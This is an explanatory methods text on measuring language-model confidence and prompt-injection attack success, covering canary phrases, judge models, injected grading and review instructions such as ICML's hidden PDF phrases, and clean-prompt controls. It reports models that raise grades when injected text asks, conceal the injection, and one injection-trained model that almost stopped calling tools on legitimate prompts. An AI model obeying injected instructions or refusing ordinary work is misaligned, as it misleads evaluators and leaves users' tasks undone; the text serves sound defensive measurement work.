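Models tend to state their confidence in round numbers. All four models in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* gave multiples of 5, mostly between 80% and 100%. To see how this affects the metrics, suppose a model's underlying confidence on eight questions is 91, 92, 94, 95, 96, 97, 98 and 99%, and it always writes the nearest multiple of 5. One treatment, a request for caution, lowers the underlying confidence by 2 points on every question. Another mentions a source with 95% accuracy, and the model writes "95%" every time.

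| Question | Control | "Cautious" | "Told 95%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| 3 | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| 4 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 6 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 7 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 8 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| **Exact match with control** | | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| **Mean signed change** | | −1.9 | 0 |
| **Signed-rank p** | | 0.25 | 1 |
| **Spearman's ρ** | | 0.73 | undefined |

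Measured by exact match, the request for caution appears to have had no effect on most questions, although it lowered the confidence on all of them. Some scores would also match by chance. If the model assigned two 90s, four 95s and two 100s at random each time, 37.5% of its scores would match on average.

The mean change is close to the true value of −2, but only because the eight questions are spread out. If the underlying confidence had been 96% on every question, a drop to 94% would have left every score at 95 and the mean change at 0. If it had been 98%, the same two-point drop would have lowered every score from 100 to 95, for a mean change of −5. In the "told 95%" condition, the mean change is zero even though the model now gives every question the same score.

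Five ties in the "cautious" condition leave the signed-rank test with only three changes, too few for a significant result. The rank correlation instead overstates the change. It falls to 0.73, which looks like a moderate reshuffling, although the order of the underlying confidence is unchanged.

Worded scales can make the clustering worse. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asks models to choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The top class covers 90% to 100%, so nearly every score in the table would fall into it, and neither treatment's effect would be visible. Such a scale works better for questions that the model is often unsure about.

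When token probabilities are available, a researcher can avoid rounding by using the whole distribution of possible scores. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* records the probability of every answer from "0%" to "100%". Suppose the scores 90%, 95% and 100% have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 under the control, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 under the treatment. The most likely score is 95% in both cases, but the average falls from 95% to 93.5%.

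The calculation has to use every digit of the score, because some models write numbers one digit at a time. For these models, 90, 95 and 99 all begin with the same token, and so do 10 and 100. Zhao and colleagues used only the first token of each score. Their scale ended at 99, so they avoided confusing 100 with 10, but their measure couldn't detect a change from 95 to 90 on such a model.

### Repeating a number or changing an answer

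If a prompt cites an atlas with 70% accuracy and the model then reports 70% confidence in the atlas's answer, it may simply have repeated the number. But 70% is also the correct conclusion for a model that had no idea beforehand. The two explanations make different predictions on questions where the model did have an opinion. If q is the initial probability of the atlas's answer, it should become

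qa / [qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)].

When *a* is 70%, initial probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80% should become 37%, 70% and 90%. A model that only repeats the number will give 70% in all three cases. Real models won't match the formula exactly, as Gemma's overreaction to opposing advice shows, but their stated confidence should still vary with their initial probability.

Another test is to mention the number where it shouldn't matter. Kumaran and colleagues do this with their neutral advice, which states the adviser's accuracy but withholds the advice. If the model's stated confidence moves towards 70% when the prompt says 70%, and towards 90% when it says 90%, the model is probably repeating what it read.

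To find out whether the answers changed, the researcher should ask for them in separate conversations that don't mention confidence. The researcher can then count the flips towards and away from the atlas's answer, compared with the neutral baseline, and measure the log-odds of that answer if the model's probabilities are available. If only the stated confidence changes, the model is repeating the number it was given. If the log-odds change but no answers flip, the atlas had an effect too small to change any answers. A model can also repeat the number on every question and change its answer on some.

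Finally, all the confidence scores must refer to the same option. Suppose the model first answers "south" with 80% confidence and then, after reading about the atlas, answers "north" with 70%. The reported confidence fell by only 10 points, but the model's stated probability that Quito is in the north rose from 20% to 70%.

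## Measuring the effect of prompt injection

Researchers usually report the effect of an injected instruction, or prompt injection, as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model did what the injected text asked:

ASR = successful attempts / all attempts.

Researchers can decide which prompt injection attempts succeeded by searching the output for a fixed phrase or a particular action, having another model judge the output, or, if the tested model assigns scores, comparing its scores with and without the injected text. The measured success rate for the same outputs can vary greatly depending on the method.

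### What the rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds by the criterion the researcher cares about. That criterion might be an expert's reading of a company's policy, but in practice a judge (a person, a program or a model) applies an approximation of it. Two rates are comparable if they estimate comparable probabilities and the judge measures each one accurately. The paper is about jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules, but the same reasoning applies to injections.

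Rates often stop being comparable because studies allow different numbers of attempts. Many count an item as a success if any of K attempts works. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an attack with a 1% chance of working per attempt has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. Two studies of the same attack on the same model could therefore report success rates of 1% and 60%.

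A few failed attempts therefore prove little. Even 100 failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 3%, just as zero flips in 100 items are compatible with a true flip rate of about 3%. At that success rate, someone who tried 90 times would have a more than 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Canary strings and tool calls

In a canary string test, the tester injects an instruction to output a fixed phrase, and a program searches each output for that phrase. For agents, the tester instead injects an instruction to take a specific action, such as sending a message, and the program checks whether the model called the tool for that action.

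A search for the exact phrase misses some successful attacks because the model may paraphrase the canary. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, hid instructions in papers that told a model to open its review with a particular phrase. When the instruction was in a different language from the review, words often changed in translation, so the researchers also counted openings that were at least 80% similar to the phrase. Even then, only 34% to 40% of reviews matched, depending on the model. A looser standard also matches more text by chance, so researchers should apply it to the control outputs too.

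The model may also encode the phrase, for example by writing it backwards or putting dashes between its letters. A program can undo common encodings before searching for the phrase, but it can undo only the encodings its author anticipated.

An attack is harder to score when the model follows only part of the injected instructions. A grader that reads "write this phrase and give full marks" may give full marks but leave out the phrase. An agent told to send a message may call the requested tool but enter the wrong recipient. A strict check would count both as failed attacks, although the injected text changed what the model did. Recording each step separately is more informative. For the agent, this means recording whether it called the tool and whether it used the requested details.

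Canaries can also produce false positives. A model that warns the user about a hidden instruction may quote the canary phrase in its warning, and a simple search would count that as a successful attack.

Finally, a canary measures whether a model follows an embedded instruction, not whether it would do harm. A model might write a harmless phrase on request but refuse to forward someone's emails. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately absurd criterion that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply this criterion without error, but the results would reveal nothing about safety.

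### The hidden phrases at ICML 2026

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used canaries to identify reviewers who had broken a promise not to use language models. For each submitted paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, for a model to include both phrases in its review. They identified 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model, and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers.

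A match is very strong evidence that the reviewer used a model that had read the PDF. There are about 14 billion possible pairs of phrases, so a reviewer who hadn't seen the pair would almost never write it. In an update on 26 March, the organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. They also checked every flagged review by hand, in case a reviewer had found the hidden instruction and was only reporting it. A match doesn't show how much of the review the model wrote, and the organisers say they didn't judge the reviews' quality or the reviewers' intentions.

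The low error rate depends on drawing the phrases at random. Rao and colleagues, whose method ICML adapted, illustrate this with 1,200 possible opening phrases. Someone who hasn't seen the hidden instruction has at most a 1 in 1,200 chance of using the opening drawn for that paper, whatever their writing style. A Bonferroni correction would make the test useless for a large conference. Even with only 100 reviews, the correction requires p ≤ 0.0005, but the smallest p-value a match can have is 1/1,200, or about 0.0008.

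Rao and colleagues instead limit the total number of chance matches. Suppose 12 of 10,000 human-written reviews happen to begin with one of the 1,200 openings. Each of the 12 has a 1 in 1,200 chance of matching the opening chosen for its paper, so the chance of even one false accusation is at most 12/1,200, or 1%. If this bound is too high, the method leaves out some reviews or phrases.

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) also hid phrases in papers in 2026. The phrases included "This work addresses the central challenge", according to The Transmitter (2026), a neuroscience news site. Many reviewers could write that unprompted, so its appearance in a review is good evidence of the hidden prompt's effect only if the organisers drew the phrase at random from a large set or combined it with others. The organisers declined to discuss the details.

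The absence of the phrases shows much less. In ICML's tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. Rao and colleagues found that over 94% of marked reviews kept their mark when another model paraphrased them, but reviewers who knew about the method could still remove the instruction, delete the phrases or rewrite the review themselves. The method was public knowledge for almost the entire review period.

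Suppose that models wrote 10% of the reviews by people who had promised not to use them, and that the phrases survived in half of those. Of every 100 reviews, 5 would contain the phrases. Models would also have written 5 of the remaining 95, so finding no phrases would lower the probability that a model wrote a given review only from 10% to about 5%.

The count of 795 reviews is therefore probably too low. They are about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed some use of models, so the share among those who had promised not to use them must be higher.

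A canary can also affect the people it is meant to test. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, told The Transmitter that he found a hidden instruction after converting a paper's PDF to a Word document. At first, he rejected the paper because he thought its authors had added the instruction.

### Judge models

Many injected instructions don't ask for a fixed phrase, so researchers usually use another model, called a judge, to decide whether the reply followed the instruction. The judge's recall is the share of successful injections that it identifies, and its precision is the share of the injections it labels successful that actually were.

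*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark. Three people labelled each reply, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. One judge was a classifier trained for this task, and the other three were small general models with a short grading prompt. Each judge's false alarm rate is calculated from the published counts, which imply that about 270 of the replies were harmful. The last two columns apply these rates to 100 attempts, 40 of which really succeeded.

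| Judge | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate | Real successes found, of 40 | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 39 | 49% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 26 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 1% | 7 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 1% | 2 | 3% |

The figures in the last column differ so much that they could be mistaken for results from four different attacks. The two Qwen judges have high precision but miss most of the successes. Larger models would probably do better, and Gao didn't tune the grading prompt. The replies also come from jailbreak tests, so judges may make different errors on prompt injections.

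Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the classifier this gives 41%, close to the true 40%. But it works here mainly because 45% of the validation replies were harmful, a similar share. If only 5% of attacks really succeeded, the classifier would report 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would still leave 17%. With recall r and false alarm rate f, a better correction is

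true rate = (reported rate − f) / (r − f),

which gives 5% in this case and 40% in the earlier one.

Also running the judge on control outputs removes the false alarms from the comparison, but the measured effect is still smaller than the true one. If the true rate is 0% without the injection and 40% with it, the classifier measures a difference of 33 points, and Qwen2.5-3B measures 2 points.

Both the correction and the comparison assume that the judge makes errors at the same rate in every condition, but a treatment can easily change that rate. Gao took harmful replies that the judges had correctly identified and added a sentence of refusal to the start of each. The three general judges changed their verdicts on 39% to 88% of these replies, and the classifier changed its verdict on 0.4%. If a new system prompt made a model apologise before following the injected instruction, a general judge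 could measure a large fall in attack success even though the attacks still succeeded.

Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success takes fewer resources but can be badly wrong. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three open models both this way and with a model judge. A translation attack had a success rate of 96.0% by the first method, the highest of the eight, and 2.7% by the second, the lowest. The researchers note that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. But they also read the final replies from one of the models, and 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English. Those replies contained no refusal, but they didn't do what the attacker wanted.

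Allowing several attempts makes false alarms more damaging. If a judge wrongly marks 16% of failed attempts as successes and its errors are independent, the chance that it reports at least one success in ten failed attempts is over 80%.

### Changes in an assigned score

When the injected text asks for a higher mark, the researcher can compare the marks directly. But "success" still needs a definition, as the eight essays show:

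| Condition | Essays with a higher mark | Mean gain | Failing essays that now pass (pass mark 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | 4 of 8 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| "Raised" | 8 of 8 | +3 | 0 of 4 |
| "Reordered" | 4 of 8 | 0 | 0 of 4 |

The repeat run, which had no injection, has a success rate of 50% if any increase in the mark counts as a success. The plea for generosity raised every mark, but its success rate is zero if only a pass counts.

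*Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) reports both the share of answers whose score rose after an injection and the average gain as a fraction of the grading scale. It criticises an earlier study, *GradingAttack* (2026), for measuring only how much an injection reduces grading accuracy, because a student who plants an injection wants a higher score. Accuracy also falls when scores drop, and raising the scores given by an overly strict grader could even improve accuracy.

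The study tested five models on 30 questions with 100 student answers each, using three kinds of injection. On average, 56.9% of scores rose. The success rate, meaning the share of scores that rose, often didn't reflect how much scores changed. With one kind of injection, Gemini 3 Flash raised between 84% and 91% of scores on all four datasets, but the average gain ranged from 20% to 76% of the scale. On one dataset, the same injection raised only 0.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores but lowered its average score by 6.5% of the scale, a statistically significant drop that the success rate doesn't show. Perhaps the model penalised answers that contained the injection.

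In April 2026, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School ran a larger test of graders, reported in *This is an Excellent Paper* (2026), using 72 student papers and 72 professional research papers. Each model awarded 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria, for a total out of 10. Each paper had a control version and six injected versions, one for each combination of instruction length (short or long) and position (beginning, middle or end). Every model graded every version ten times at temperature 1, giving 1,440 gradings per model and condition. The researchers anchored the scoring towards the middle of the scale so that scores had room to rise.

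Across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the injections raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 10. This increase was statistically significant but too small to matter for most grading. The injections raised scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, by nearly 20 percentage points, or about 2 points out of 10.

Although the average was 2.6, Gemini 3 Pro's scores rose by more than 10 points when the long instruction came at the beginning or middle of the longer papers, and hardly at all when it came at the end. Testing only the end position would have missed this effect. The injections were also simple, and the researchers expect more sophisticated attacks to have larger effects. Li, Filippov and colleagues' results support this caution, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted two kinds of injection but not the third.

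GPT-4o mini also extracted the scores from all the models' replies. The injections influenced this model the most, so a sample of those scores would be worth checking by hand.

Whether a model mentions an injection is a poor manipulation check, because a model may detect the injection without mentioning it. The newer models mentioned it in only 1.4% of trials, and GPT-4o mini never did. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 0.1% of trials, even though its scores barely moved. The long instruction also prohibited mentioning the injection, so a model that didn't mention it may have been complying.

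An older model can respond much more strongly. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes a small test in which GPT-4.1 graded 100 essays by ninth-grade students with and without an injected instruction. The injection raised scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and every essay gained at least 2 points. The grading prompt had no protection against injections.

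Some studies count changes that cross an important threshold. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 conference papers with and without a hidden request for a positive review. Among papers that a model rated below 8 out of 10 without the request, they counted how many ratings rose, how many reached 8 and how many reviews became less critical. They found that the request can raise a substantial fraction of weak papers to acceptance-level ratings, depending on the model.

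The first two measures overlap to different degrees because the conferences used different scales. Two of them allowed only the ratings 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so any rise from 6 reached at least 8. The third also allowed 7, so a paper could rise from 6 without reaching the threshold of 8. If ratings vary between runs, selecting papers by their original rating also creates a bias, because some papers got a low rating by chance and would rise in a second run even without the injection. The study would need to rerun the same papers without the injection to measure how many.

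In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), hidden instructions inflated review ratings but hardly changed the topics that the reviews discussed. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the topic distributions was 0.0003 for strengths and 0.0010 for weaknesses. A researcher who measured only topics would have missed the change in ratings.

### The clean-prompt control

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model resists attacks. A test of agents published by an independent researcher in 2026 illustrates this problem. It counted an attack as successful if the model called the tool requested by the injected text. The work isn't peer-reviewed, so its numbers need confirmation.

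The researcher trained several open models to resist injections, and Mistral Nemo improved the most, by 82 percentage points. The researcher then removed the injected text from 89 prompts and ran the original and trained models on what remained. The original model called a tool on 65 of these clean prompts, and the trained model called one on only 1. The trained model had almost stopped using tools, including the ones its users needed, and a model that never calls a tool gets a perfect score on this kind of injection test.

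A clean-prompt control is a run of the same tasks without the injected text. Comparing an original model with a modified one requires four conditions, because each model is tested on both clean and injected prompts. If the attack success rate falls and performance on clean prompts stays the same, the modified model is probably more resistant to injection. If both fall, the attacks may be failing only because the model carries out fewer instructions of any kind.

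Llama 3.1 8B passed this control. Its resistance rose from 22.2% to 84.4% after training, and both versions acted on all 89 clean prompts. On the 90 injected test prompts, the trained model called the tool that the user's task required 73 times, refused 3 times and followed the injection 14 times. The count of 73 is the most useful figure because it excludes refusals, which leave the user's task undone. However, the researcher checked only whether the model acted, not whether it completed the task correctly.

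Graders need the same control, because a grader that gives every essay 50 marks would also be unaffected by an injected request for a higher mark. Li, Filippov and colleagues added protective instructions to their grading prompts and compared the scores of ordinary answers with and without them. The average absolute difference was less than 1% of the scale, so the protection had little effect on normal grading.

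### Detectors and fixed cut-offs

The independent researcher also tested detectors, which are programs that score how likely a text is to contain an injection. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 had a mean AUC of 0.73 on three datasets, well above chance, but it flagged no texts at the fixed cut-off of 0.5.

These results are compatible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a detector gives two injected texts 0.30 and 0.20 and two clean texts 0.10 and 0.05, its AUC is 1, but a cut-off of 0.5 would miss both injected texts. A cut-off of 0.15 would separate the injected texts from the clean ones. Researchers should choose the cut-off on separate labelled examples and report how many attacks the detector catches and how many clean texts it wrongly flags.

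Combining those two figures into one can hide a useless detector. Two others in the same test had an F1 of 0.67 because they flagged every text. When half the texts contain injections, flagging everything gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so

F1 = 2 × (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67.
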